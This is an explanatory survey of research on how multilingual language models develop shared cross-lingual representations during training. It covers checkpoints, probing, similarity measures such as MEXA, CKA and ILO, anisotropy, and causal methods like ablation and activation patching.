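# How learning languages during training shapes the internal representations of multilingual language models

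## What does it mean for a language model to learn a language?

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely a piece of text is, usually by predicting the next word from the words before it. A multilingual model does this in several languages with a single set of weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine what the network computes. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them little by little to improve the predictions. The model learns grammar and vocabulary this way, rather than from rules entered by a programmer. To study this process, researchers compare copies of the weights saved at many points in training. Much of this research examines how the network comes to handle different languages partly with the same internal machinery during training, although the training objective doesn't require this.

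### From a sentence to a prediction

Before a language model processes the English sentence *The cat sleeps* or its French translation *Le chat dort*, a program called a tokenizer splits the sentence into tokens, which come from a fixed list of words and word pieces. Short common words tend to be single tokens, while a rarer word such as *incorrectly* may be split into two or three. All the model's languages use the same list, so words from different languages can share tokens, which researchers call token overlap. For example, *animal* can share tokens across English, French and Spanish because it is spelled the same in all three. *Cat* and *chat* look similar but share no tokens if each is a single token.

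Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and its value after any layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. *Copy First, Translate Later* (Körner, Matveev and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that researchers at LMU Munich built to study language learning. It has 24 layers, and each vector contains 2,048 numbers.

A layer has two parts. The attention block lets a position draw on earlier positions, so that the hidden state at *chat* can take in the *Le* before it. The feed-forward block works on each position alone: it spreads the vector over a longer list of values, the neurons, applies a nonlinear function to them and compresses the outcome back to the original length. Both blocks add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural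 networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write layer ℓ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where *h* stands for the hidden states, Attn for the attention block and MLP for the feed-forward block (the formula leaves out a rescaling step). Added up over all layers, the last hidden state is the starting vector plus everything the layers have contributed. That is why it makes sense to stop halfway and ask what the sum contains so far.

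Finally, an output layer turns the hidden state at *chat* into a probability for every token on the list. If the actual next token, *dort*, gets 2 percent, the loss for that prediction is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9; at 25 percent it would be about 1.4. In one training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the training program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the average loss. The LMU model finished at a loss of 2.58, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 1 in 13. One step covers some 370,000 tokens in the LMU model and 8.4 million in Prelude, a model from the European project OpenEuroLLM, so token counts are better than step counts for comparing models.

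Most current models predict the next token. An older type, the masked language model, fills in hidden words from the text on both sides. XLM-R, a widely used model trained on 100 languages, is a masked language model.

### Why sharing is a puzzle

This training procedure doesn't pair *The cat sleeps* with *Le chat dort*. The loss on French text falls when the model gets better at French, and a network could in principle achieve that with separate French and English halves that have no connections between them. The LMU model, for example, was trained on text that was half English, with each of eight other languages supplying 6.25 percent, drawn at random. The researchers added no parallel text (the same sentences in two languages), though the training data included a little because the web contains some.

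Multilingual models show cross-lingual transfer, meaning that training in one language improves performance in another. Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*, trained small classifiers on the hidden states of a replica of XLM-R to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For 12 of the 14 languages other than English, a classifier trained only on examples in that language did at least as well on English as on that language, which could not happen if the model represented each language entirely separately.

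Researchers still disagree about why languages converge inside a model. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) lists similar word order, the use of the same weights for all languages, and imbalanced training data among the possible causes. Some models are also trained on translations. EuroLLM, a model of mainly European languages, had parallel text deliberately included in its training data. Sharing in EuroLLM therefore cannot by itself show that languages converge unaided, and the LMU model is a better test of that.

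### Acquisition and processing

The literature sometimes uses the same words for acquisition and processing in language models. Acquisition is the change in a model's weights, and in the hidden states they produce, over thousands of training steps. Processing is what a finished model does with an input, such as passing *Le chat* through its layers while the weights stay fixed. "Early" can therefore mean a low layer or an early point in training, and a claim about one implies nothing about the other.

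It is also hard to tell from a finished model how it learned. Suppose its hidden states for *cat* and *chat* are nearly the same in the middle layers. They may have been alike since the model first had a usable representation of cats, or the model may have built separate English and French representations and merged them later. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) tests the second possibility, which requires more than the final weights. A finished model may also show little sign of earlier stages. For example, the LMU model went through a long period of copying words it should have translated, but much of this copying had faded by the end of training.

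Whether a model has learned a language depends on the measure. The simplest is its prediction loss on text in that language. Another is whether grammatical information can be read from its hidden states. These two measures can move in opposite directions. In the XLM-R replica, prediction kept improving for every language until the end of training, while some of the grammar scores fell. Neither measure shows whether French has its own representation or shares one with English. That depends on a third property, cross-lingual alignment, which is the degree to which text with the same meaning has similar hidden states in different languages.

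### The end state that learning has to explain

Studies of fully trained models mostly report three stages. Early layers convert the input language into a representation that is largely common to all languages, middle layers work on that representation, and late layers turn the result into words in the output language. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) summarizes recent work this way, and *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports the same sequence in a small Llama model completing prompts such as "English: Flower, Français:". The common middle part is called the shared concept space, though it still contains information about which language the text is in. In all 21 models that Holmström and colleagues examined, a simple classifier could identify which of ten languages a text was in, from any layer, with at least 96 percent accuracy.

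Researchers disagree about how much the middle layers rely on English. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue that these layers use a space centered on English (or whichever language dominates training), rather than a space neutral between languages or a separate space for each input language. They mainly used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a middle layer's hidden state to see which word it would predict there. While the models wrote Mandarin, the English equivalent of the coming word appeared for 71 percent of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69 percent in Mixtral-8x22B, 55 percent in Llama-3.1-70B and 41 percent in Aya-23-35B, which covers the most languages of the four.

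That spread suggests that the lean comes from training rather than from a fixed property of such networks, although Schut and colleagues note that language coverage does not explain the gap between Mixtral and Llama. The method also has a weakness, because a middle hidden state may not suit the output layer. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites work in which shared middle representations arose largely regardless of the language mix. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) describes an intermediate view, in which the dominant training language helps structure a common space. The debate was still going on in September 2026, when *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) appeared.

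### Three ways for a model to meet a second language

In joint training, the languages come mixed together from the first step. XLM-R, BLOOM and the LMU model all learned this way.

Sequential training starts with one language and adds another later. The most systematic collection of models for studying this is Beetle, for which Salhan, Arnett and colleagues (2026) trained 285 small bilingual models, always with English as the second language, and 45 monolingual ones for comparison. Some bilingual models get equal amounts of both languages throughout, while others get only the first language for half or 80 percent of the run before English gradually comes in. A later start usually also means less English. English makes up 10 percent of the tokens on the latest schedule and 50 percent on the balanced one, so differences between these models could come from either the timing or the amount of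 English. One schedule partly compensates by raising English to two thirds of the mix after the halfway point, which brings its share of all training tokens to 33.5 percent. All these schedules keep the first language in the mix, whereas a model that stops training on its first language may lose much of it.

Continued pretraining trains an existing model further on new text, often to add a language. This is in effect sequential training on a larger scale, except that the experimenter inherits the first phase and the tokenizer instead of designing them. The Swiss AI Initiative made *Apertus v1.5 8B* this way, by training Apertus 1.0 further on a mix of new data that included more than text.

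### Saved copies of a model, and the gaps between them

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. With a series of checkpoints, researchers can run the same test at different stages of training. Few multilingual models have come with such a series. XLM-R was released only in its final form, so the researchers who made the XLM-R replica had to retrain the model from scratch. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues obtained the EuroLLM checkpoints through one of that model's developers. Since then, the Swiss AI Initiative has published intermediate weights for *Apertus* (2025), which covers far more languages than any of the others. Hugging Face has done the same for SmolLM3, as described on its *SmolLM3 Checkpoints* page. OLMo, which was trained on English but accidentally gained some ability in other languages, serves as a comparison.

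| Model | Parameters | Languages | Length of training | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R replica | about 270M | 100 | 1.5M steps | 39: every 5,000 steps up to 50,000, then every 50,000 |
| BLOOM (smaller versions) | 560M–7.1B | 46 | 350B tokens | 4 to 8 per model |
| EuroLLM | 1.7B | mainly European | 4T tokens | 26, on average about 150B tokens apart |
| Apertus | 8B and 70B | over 1,800 | 15T tokens | intermediate weights public |
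| OLMo 2 | 7B | English, others by accident | about 929,000 steps in the main stage | from step 1,000 (OLMo 3: from step 0) |
| SmolLM3 | 3B | 6 main, 3 more in part | 11.2T tokens | 118, about 94B tokens apart |
| LMU Munich model | 1.7B | 9 | 37B tokens | 200, 185M tokens apart |
| Beetle | 125M | 2 per bilingual model | 100M–24B tokens | about 30 per model, dense at the start of each phase |
| OpenEuroLLM Prelude | 9B | 36 | 10T tokens planned | saved about every 20B tokens |

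No collection of checkpoints is best at everything. The large models resemble those in actual use, but their checkpoints are far apart, and some of the BLOOM checkpoints are faulty. Among the models with more than a billion parameters, the LMU model has by far the most closely spaced checkpoints, but its run ends at 37 billion tokens, while it was still improving. The data mix for EuroLLM and SmolLM3 changed during training. For example, EuroLLM's parallel text mostly paired English with another language for the first 90 percent of training, then covered many other language pairs. A change in the hidden states after that point may come from the new data mix or from additional training.

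Storage is one reason for the wide gaps between checkpoints. Each Prelude checkpoint takes up 18 gigabytes, so saving one every 2,400 steps over the planned run comes to nearly 500 files, or about nine terabytes.

SmolLM3's checkpoints miss the start of training, when a lot happens. The LMU model first translated words without any token overlap after about 11 billion tokens, by which point it had some 59 checkpoints. SmolLM3's first checkpoint after the starting point comes at 94 billion tokens, more than twice the length of the entire LMU run. If SmolLM3 gained the same ability at a comparable point, its checkpoints would show only that this happened somewhere in the first 94 billion tokens. The figure of 11 billion does not carry over exactly, because the LMU model had by then seen only about 0.7 billion tokens of each language other than English, and Körner, Matveev and colleagues stress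 that other data or test words could change the timing. But the ability would have to appear more than eight times later in SmolLM3 for the checkpoints to show the model without it after training began.

The XLM-R replica's learning was also concentrated early in training. On one test of grammar, every language had reached 98 percent of its best score by step 20,000, the fourth of 39 checkpoints. If checkpoints had been saved only every 50,000 steps, the first would have come after all of that improvement. BLOOM's 1.7-billion-parameter version does have checkpoints from steps 1,000 and 10,000, according to *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), but the next is at 50,000.

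One remedy is to space checkpoints by doubling. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses OLMo 3 checkpoints from the first stage of training that begin at steps 0, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000. In sequential training, however, the gaps between checkpoints are wide by the time the second language is introduced. Salhan and colleagues therefore restart the doubling at the beginning of each phase, so Beetle's checkpoints are as closely spaced at the start of English training as at the start of training overall.

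## How can one read what a half-trained model represents?

To see what a checkpoint represents, researchers run sentences through it, record the hidden states and relate them to linguistic features. They use probes to test whether a classifier can predict a property such as grammatical number from the hidden states, and similarity measures to compare the hidden states of different languages. Both methods can mislead, and so can the logit lens, which is least reliable at the start of training, when the model is changing fastest.

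### Probing layer by layer

To test whether a checkpoint distinguishes *cat* from *cats*, a researcher starts with sentences in which linguists have marked every noun as singular or plural. The researcher runs them through the checkpoint and stores the hidden state at each noun after every layer. (If the tokenizer splits a noun, the last piece usually stands for the whole word.) For each layer, a linear classifier then learns one weight for each value in the hidden state and uses the weighted sum to predict singular or plural, while the model itself stays frozen. The score for that layer at that checkpoint is the classifier's accuracy on examples held back from its training. For the LMU model, with 24 layers and 200 checkpoints, tracing a single property this way would require 4,800 classifiers.

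That is less work than it sounds, because some linear classifiers have an exact solution. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, used

$$W = (X^\top X + \alpha I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

where each row of *X* is one hidden state, *Y* contains the correct labels, *I* is the identity matrix, α keeps the weights small and *W* is the resulting classifier.

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. Guessing among ten equally common languages gets 10 percent, while always answering "singular" gets 80 percent if 80 percent of the nouns in a corpus are singular. Another baseline is the same model at step 0, before any training. Random weights still give each token its own vector, so a probe can learn which vectors belong to plural nouns even though the model has learned nothing. Only the improvement over step 0 comes from training. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran this baseline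 in *Learning to Read Out* on Pythia, a family of mainly English models. In their grammar tests, they also put all prompts with the same noun in either the probe's training data or its test data, so that the probe could not score well by memorizing nouns.

Much of a probe's accuracy can come from memorization. Li and Subramani probed 25 models, covering six languages in total, for inflection (what *walked* and *jumped* have in common) and word identity (what *walk* and *walked* have in common). To estimate memorization, they gave every word form a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. For word identity, linear probes reached 80 to 100 percent accuracy in the early layers of the English models, but selectivity was close to zero because the probes learned the random labels about as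 well. For inflection, accuracy was above 90 percent at most depths in every language except Turkish, with selectivity between 0.4 and 0.6, so the evidence that the models represent inflection is much stronger.

Across training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B, probing accuracy for word identity tended to fall while selectivity slowly rose. Part of the fall in accuracy may just be that the hidden states became harder for the probe to memorize, so accuracy alone doesn't show that the models were losing information about words.

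Even with good selectivity, high accuracy shows only that the information is present in a form that a simple classifier can extract. Testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention. Low accuracy is harder to interpret because the model may not represent the property at all, or may represent it at a different token or in a form that no linear classifier can separate. There may also be too few examples, as with the rare words and forms that accounted for most of the errors in Li and Subramani's probes.

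A small neural network can replace the linear classifier to check for nonlinear information, but it can also memorize more. For word identity, such probes were slightly more accurate than linear ones but less selective. For identifying a text's language, *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports an average gap of less than one percentage point between the two kinds of probe. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) applies language probes of this kind across the checkpoints of a BLOOM model.

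### Comparing translations

To test whether languages share a representation, researchers usually give the model translations and compare the hidden states, because probing each language separately doesn't show this. They first reduce each sentence to one vector, often by averaging over its tokens. In a model that reads from left to right, however, the first hidden state contains nothing about the rest of the sentence. *MEXA* (Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives later tokens more weight. If *Le chat dort* has three tokens, their weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

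The usual way to compare two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The trouble is that a cosine of 0.8 between a sentence and its translation may be high or low, depending on how similar unrelated sentences are in that model. MEXA deals with this by asking whether each sentence is closer to its own translation than to any other sentence. For *n* sentence pairs, the score at one layer is

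$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big(c_{ii} > \max_{j \neq i}\{c_{ij},\, c_{ji}\}\Big)$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the cosine between sentence *i* in French, say, and sentence *j* in English. The symbol **1** stands for 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose three sentences give these cosines, with French sentences as rows and English ones as columns:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.90 & 0.70 & 0.60 \\ 0.80 & 0.75 & 0.50 \\ 0.60 & 0.50 & 0.80 \end{pmatrix}$$

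The translations lie on the diagonal. The first pair matches because its cosine of 0.90 is higher than the other values in its row (0.70 and 0.60) and column (0.80 and 0.60). The third pair also matches, since 0.80 is higher than 0.60 and 0.50. The second pair doesn't match, because the second French sentence is closer to the first English sentence (0.80) than to its own translation (0.75). Two of the three pairs match, so the score is 2/3.

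With only three sentences, a score like this could easily be luck. For *n* sentences, each diagonal value has to be the largest of 2*n* − 1 numbers, which happens by chance one time in five with three sentences and one time in 199 with a hundred. Kargaran and colleagues calculate that the probability of scoring at least 0.05 by chance with 100 sentences is 0.00016.

Across nine models, MEXA scores had an average correlation of 0.90 with languages' results on multilingual tests. Plain cosine similarity did worse. For Gemma 1, for example, its correlation with a reading comprehension test was 0.77, compared with 0.93 for MEXA. Languages whose translations had a high cosine with English also tended to have a high cosine for unrelated sentences, so much of what the plain cosine measured was not meaning. *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025) reports a further improvement from computing such scores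 on neuron activations instead of sentence vectors, which raised the correlation with cross-lingual transfer from 0.77 to 0.83.

MEXA is easy to compute repeatedly during training. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) computed it for every layer at successive checkpoints of bilingual models. They found that scores generally rose, but models with higher scores did not transfer better. Scores depend on the test sentences and settings, so they are comparable only when both stay the same. MEXA also measures closeness to a single reference language, normally English, so French and Spanish could be very close to each other and still both get low scores.

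Average neuron-wise correlation, or ANC, works on individual numbers in the vector. Del and Fishel (2022), in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, take one position in the hidden state, record its value for every English sentence and for every French translation, and compute the correlation between the two lists. ANC is the average over all *d* positions:

$$\mathrm{ANC}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \big|\mathrm{corr}(X_j, Y_j)\big|$$

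Here $X_j$ and $Y_j$ are the two lists for position *j*. The formula ignores the sign because a later layer can reverse it with a negative weight. ANC assumes that position 500, for instance, has the same role in both languages. That is reasonable within one network but not between two separately trained ones.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, drops this assumption. It tests whether English sentences that are similar to each other have French translations that are also similar to each other:

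$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

*X* and *Y* contain the sentence vectors of the two languages, with each column's average subtracted, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA lies between 0 and 1. It would be 1 if the French vectors were an exact rotated copy of the English ones, even though a sentence and its translation might point in quite different directions.

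CKA can also understate how similar a model's representations of two languages are. Del and Fishel trained three versions of XLM-R on English, French, Estonian and Bulgarian, which differed only in where the network rescales its hidden states. After further training on an English inference task, all three scored 72 percent on the French version. Yet in one of them, CKA fell to around zero from the middle layer onward, though ANC did not. In those layers, the nearest of 10,000 French sentences was the correct translation for more than half of the English sentences. A second training run from a different random start gave the same CKA result.

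Interlingual local overlap, or ILO, looks at neighborhoods. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models*, introduced it to measure how thoroughly languages mix. For each French item (a sentence or a token), one finds the five nearest items in the pooled data of all languages. The bridge score *B* is the share of French items with at least three other languages among those five neighbors. Reachability, *R*, is the share of the other languages that turn up as a neighbor of any French item at all. The score for French is the harmonic mean:

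$$\mathrm{ILO} = \frac{2BR}{B+R}$$

If 40 percent of French items pass the first test and French reaches every other language, its ILO is 2 × 0.4 × 1 / 1.4, or about 0.57. A layer's score is the average over languages. One neighbor among thousands of tokens is enough for a language to count as reached, so the bridge score probably determines most comparisons. ILO measures how much languages mix rather than whether translations coincide, because neighbors need not have the same meaning to count.

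### Reading words from the middle layers

A language model's output layer has a list of weights, *w*, for each token and scores the token by the dot product *h* · *w*, where *h* is the last layer's hidden state. The logit lens computes the same scores with *h* taken from an earlier layer, so it needs no labels or translations. When von Rad and colleagues gave their models a prompt about the capital of France, the early layers produced unrelated words such as *Human*, and *Paris* appeared only in later layers.

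If *Paris* doesn't appear, the hidden state may still contain the answer in a form that doesn't suit the output layer. Early in training this is more likely, because the output layer is itself still being learned. Between two checkpoints, the score of a token changes by

$$\Delta(h \cdot w) = \Delta h \cdot w + h \cdot \Delta w + \Delta h \cdot \Delta w$$

Only the first term depends on the hidden state alone, so a word that first appears at step 1,000 may reflect a better hidden state, a better output layer, or both.

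He and colleagues separated the two by applying the output layer of one checkpoint to the hidden states of another. After *The keys to the cabinet*, Pythia-1B at step 1,000 gave *is* a higher probability than *are*. The output layer from the end of training, applied to the same hidden state, gave *are* the higher probability. In Pythia-6.9B, a probe could distinguish singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's own choice between verb forms was still at chance. The choice stayed at chance with the output layer of any other intermediate checkpoint. The lag also appears on Wikipedia text in nine languages, where the output layer from step 1,000 lowered the loss of Pythia-1B's step-256 hidden states by 1.50.

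Using the final output layer for every checkpoint is a risky fix. It raised verb-test accuracy for the step-1,000 hidden states from 80 to 92.5 percent. But accuracy fell to 56.6 percent when the researchers rotated the final layer to match the orientation of the step-1,000 output layer as closely as possible. The gain depended on how the vectors were oriented, so it is hard to treat it as a reliable measure of what the earlier model represented.

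The problem is worst between 0.4 and 1.1 percent of the way through training, when Pythia's output layer reorganized most. After that, each checkpoint's hidden states were read best by its own output layer or a neighboring checkpoint's. In models with 31 million parameters, He and colleagues changed only the learning rate of the output layer. A higher rate made the layer develop earlier and closed the gap with the probes sooner, while the final losses stayed within 0.06 of each other. When an ability appears in a model's output can therefore depend on a training setting that barely affects the final loss.

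He and colleagues list the LMU study among those that track development through the output layer. Their finding is a reason for caution about the study's earliest checkpoints, but it is unlikely to explain why translation appeared late. Pythia's reorganization was over after about 3 billion tokens, whereas the LMU model first translated words without token overlap at about 11 billion. However, words from less common languages appear less often in training, so their weights in the output layer may take longer to settle.

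### Why unrelated texts look alike

Anisotropy is the tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions whatever the text. In the layers where languages mix most, Holmström and colleagues found average cosines between 0.86 and 0.99 for randomly chosen hidden states, so a cosine of 0.95 between translations may be no higher than the average for random pairs.

The example matrix shows why MEXA uses comparisons. Suppose anisotropy turns each cosine *c* into 0.9 + 0.1*c*. The average for translations rises from 0.82 to 0.98, and the average for unrelated sentences from 0.62 to 0.96. The order of the cosines doesn't change, so MEXA remains 2/3. Real anisotropy can also change the order, so using comparisons only partly protects the score.

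A few extreme values in the hidden states often contribute to the problem. Li and Subramani measured values of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Values that large can dominate the direction of a vector and the differences between vectors. In several models, two directions account for 98 percent of the variance among the hidden states, although the vectors have thousands of dimensions.

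Shifts common to all texts and directions with large variance affect some measures more than others. ANC subtracts the average at each position, which removes any common shift. CKA does too, but it gives the most weight to the directions with the largest variance, so a few directions can determine the result. ILO depends on which neighbors are nearest, and these change little if it uses single tokens. Subtracting the common average then changed peak ILO by 0.003 on average and by at most 0.010, compared with as much as 0.127 when ILO used sentence averages.

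### Which measure to trust

In September 2026, Holmström and colleagues published the broadest test so far of whether these measures agree. They examined 21 base models (models not further trained to follow instructions) from five families, with between 125 million and 14 billion parameters. Four of the families, BLOOM, XGLM, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, are multilingual. The fifth, OPT, was trained mainly on English and served as a comparison. They used the same 1,012 sentences in each of ten languages.

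They compared CKA, ANC and ILO with a fourth measure, GMM dominance (λ), but left out MEXA, which measures only alignment with English. To compute λ, one keeps only the directions that account for 98 percent of the variance and fits a bell-shaped cloud to each language's tokens in that space. λ is the share of tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own.

As an outside check, the researchers trained each model further on English examples of five tasks: reading comprehension, inference, commonsense questions, topic classification, and finding answers in a text. They tested it on the same tasks in up to nine other languages. The transfer score is the average over the five tasks.

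| Model | λ | ILO | CKA | ANC | Transfer score | Directions with 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 3,477 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 1,702 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 2 |

XGLM shares as little between languages as OPT according to λ, but its transfer score and ILO are much closer to BLOOM's. The last column explains the disagreement, since λ is high only in models whose variance has collapsed into two directions. Language probes confirmed that λ is unreliable in these models. In the affected middle layers, a probe restricted to those two directions identified the language no better than chance, while a probe on all the remaining directions was 96 to 99 percent accurate. Information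 about language had moved to the part of the hidden state that λ discards, so the clouds overlapped whether or not the languages shared anything. This doesn't mean that anisotropy harms a model, since Qwen3 and SmolLM3 are the most anisotropic by these diagnostics and also transfer best.

The researchers computed rank correlations with the transfer score across all 21 models. A rank correlation equals 1 if two measures put the models in the same order.

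| Measure | Rank correlation with transfer | Same, controlling for model size | Tasks with a significant correlation | Within-family test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | p = 0.014 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | p = 0.40 |
| λ | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2 of 5 | p = 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 of 5 | p = 0.93 |

The last column shows the strictest control. Model families differ in data and design, so a measure could correlate strongly with transfer just by separating Qwen3 from OPT. To rule this out, Holmström and colleagues shuffled the transfer scores among models of the same family 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled data gave an equally strong correlation. Only ILO passed this test. It also did best when OPT was excluded, though its correlation fell to 0.78. In 20 of the 21 models, languages with a higher ILO tended to transfer better, and token overlap with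 English did not explain this.

XGLM is an exception here as well. Its largest version, with 7.5 billion parameters, has the highest transfer score in the family (0.60) but the lowest ILO (0.24), and the correlation between the two within the family is −0.10. This correlation is very uncertain because each family has only five models, but the XGLM results do show that ILO can rank closely related models wrongly.

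The study also has broader limits. The 21 models are not independent, so the effective sample size for comparisons between families is closer to five. All the models predict the next token, so the ranking may not hold for masked language models like XLM-R. The ten languages are comparatively well represented in training data. The researchers did not vary ILO's settings of five neighbors and three languages. The study is observational, so it does not establish whether closer representations cause better transfer. Holmström and colleagues recommend ILO as the measure that withstood their controls, "not as a validated measure of sharing", and advise reporting anisotropy alongside it.

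They also applied the measures to 59 checkpoints, 30 from BLOOM and 29 from SmolLM3. In BLOOM's 1.1-billion-parameter version, λ rose from 0.13 to 0.79 between steps 10,000 and 100,000, and ILO rose too. The researchers call this an abrupt phase transition, but they had no checkpoint between those steps, so the change could have been spread over all 90,000. Their appendix also describes the rise in ILO as more gradual. In the 3- and 7.1-billion-parameter versions, λ was already high at step 1,000. Given what λ responds to, this may show only that the variance had collapsed by then. CKA and ANC were also substantial in the middle layers from the first checkpoints, even in the smallest BLOOM model, where λ stayed low throughout. Holmström and colleagues attribute that to growing anisotropy rather than sharing. An early rise in similarity is therefore weak evidence that languages have begun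 to converge, even when measured with ANC, which is less affected by anisotropy than CKA.

SmolLM3 already had a λ of 0.81 at its first checkpoint. Its final training stage, which focused on reasoning, extended the high-λ zone from 22 to 30 layers.

Training to follow instructions also changed some models. ILO suggests that mixing increased moderately across the whole BLOOM family. ILO rose from 0.25 to 0.37 in the smallest model and by a similar amount in the larger ones. λ rose much more in the smallest model, from 0.21 to 0.84, but this may exaggerate the increase in sharing. The number of directions holding 98 percent of the variance fell from 20 to 2, which by itself tends to push λ up. In the larger models, λ barely moved because it was already high. In Qwen3 and SmolLM3, neither measure changed by more than 0.03.

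## How can one test whether a representation is used?

A probe can read grammatical number from a checkpoint's hidden states even if the checkpoint's predictions don't depend on it. Suppose two values in the hidden state are both higher for plural nouns, but every later weight that multiplies the second value is zero. A probe could use the second value to distinguish *cat* from *cats* perfectly, but changing that value would not affect any prediction. A probe may also detect something other than its target. For example, Barez and colleagues note that word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe for part of speech can score well by detecting frequency.

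To test whether a model uses some information, researchers change its hidden states and check whether the output changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies this test to a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B, after splitting the hidden states into many separate features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27 percent of the model's outputs. Removing an equally large set that mattered only to the probe changed 6 percent, and removing a random set changed 1 percent. Researchers could not tell from the probe's weights alone which features the model used.

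A model may also use information that a probe has trouble reading. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined a vision model that counts objects. The objects' hidden states in the middle layers influenced the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the last layers, the probe read the count accurately, but replacing the objects' hidden states had little effect. A model may therefore already be using information at an early checkpoint even if the probe score is low.

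### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes part of the computation, for example by setting some neurons to zero. If the model then gets worse at French, either it was relying on those neurons or the zeros produced an abnormal hidden state that later layers could not process. To make the second explanation less likely, researchers often replace a neuron's value with its average instead of zero. They also ablate random components for comparison. He et al. made this comparison using a reconstruction of Pythia-1B's final output layer, applied to hidden states from training step 1,000. Removing eight selected directions cut accuracy in choosing verb forms from 90 to 49 percent, which is about chance. Accuracy was 93 percent when they removed matched random directions instead.

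Ablation has cast doubt on some claims about language-specific neurons, which researchers often identify by how selectively they activate for one language. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) reports that Le and Li tested neurons chosen this way directly and found that they scored near zero on a measure of whether they were specifically necessary for that language. A null result does not prove that a component is unused, however, because other components may compensate for the ablated one.

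Activation patching replaces a hidden state, or the output of one component, with its counterpart from another run. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* uses it to study verb endings. After a Spanish prompt that ends in *Tú met*, the next token should be *es* (*metes*, "you put"), while after *Yo met* it should be *o* (*meto*, "I put"). The researchers ran both prompts and copied the output of one attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in an attention block) from the *Tú* run into the *Yo* run. If this raises the score of *es*, that head's output carries information that affects the ending. Repeating the test for every head shows which heads affect the ending, and the results can be compared between languages.

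### Causal tracing step by step

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that researchers mostly use to locate facts. Schut and colleagues explain it with the prompt *The capital of Canada is*, which the model should complete with *Ottawa*.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researcher stores the hidden state of every token after every layer and notes the probability of *Ottawa*.
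2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vector for *Canada* before it enters the first layer. The noise spreads through the network, and the probability of *Ottawa* should fall.
3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run with the same noise but puts back one clean hidden state, at one token and one layer. The later layers then compute their results from this mixture.
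4. The indirect effect of that hidden state is the restored probability minus the corrupted one:

$$\mathrm{IE}_{\ell,i} = p_{\text{restored}(\ell,i)} - p_{\text{corrupted}}$$

where ℓ is the layer and *i* the token. If each word of the prompt is one token, a model with 24 layers needs 120 restored runs to cover every position. The trace is the resulting grid of effects, usually an average over many facts.

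The details of such a test affect its result. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, used noise with three times the standard deviation of the subject vectors and averaged the results over ten noise samples. They found that probabilities exaggerated the importance of some tokens relative to others, so they relied mainly on the output layer's raw scores. To trace attention and feed-forward blocks separately, they restored about 12 percent of the layers at once, because neighboring layers contribute gradually to the same result. Restoring several layers together makes small effects visible but locates them less precisely.

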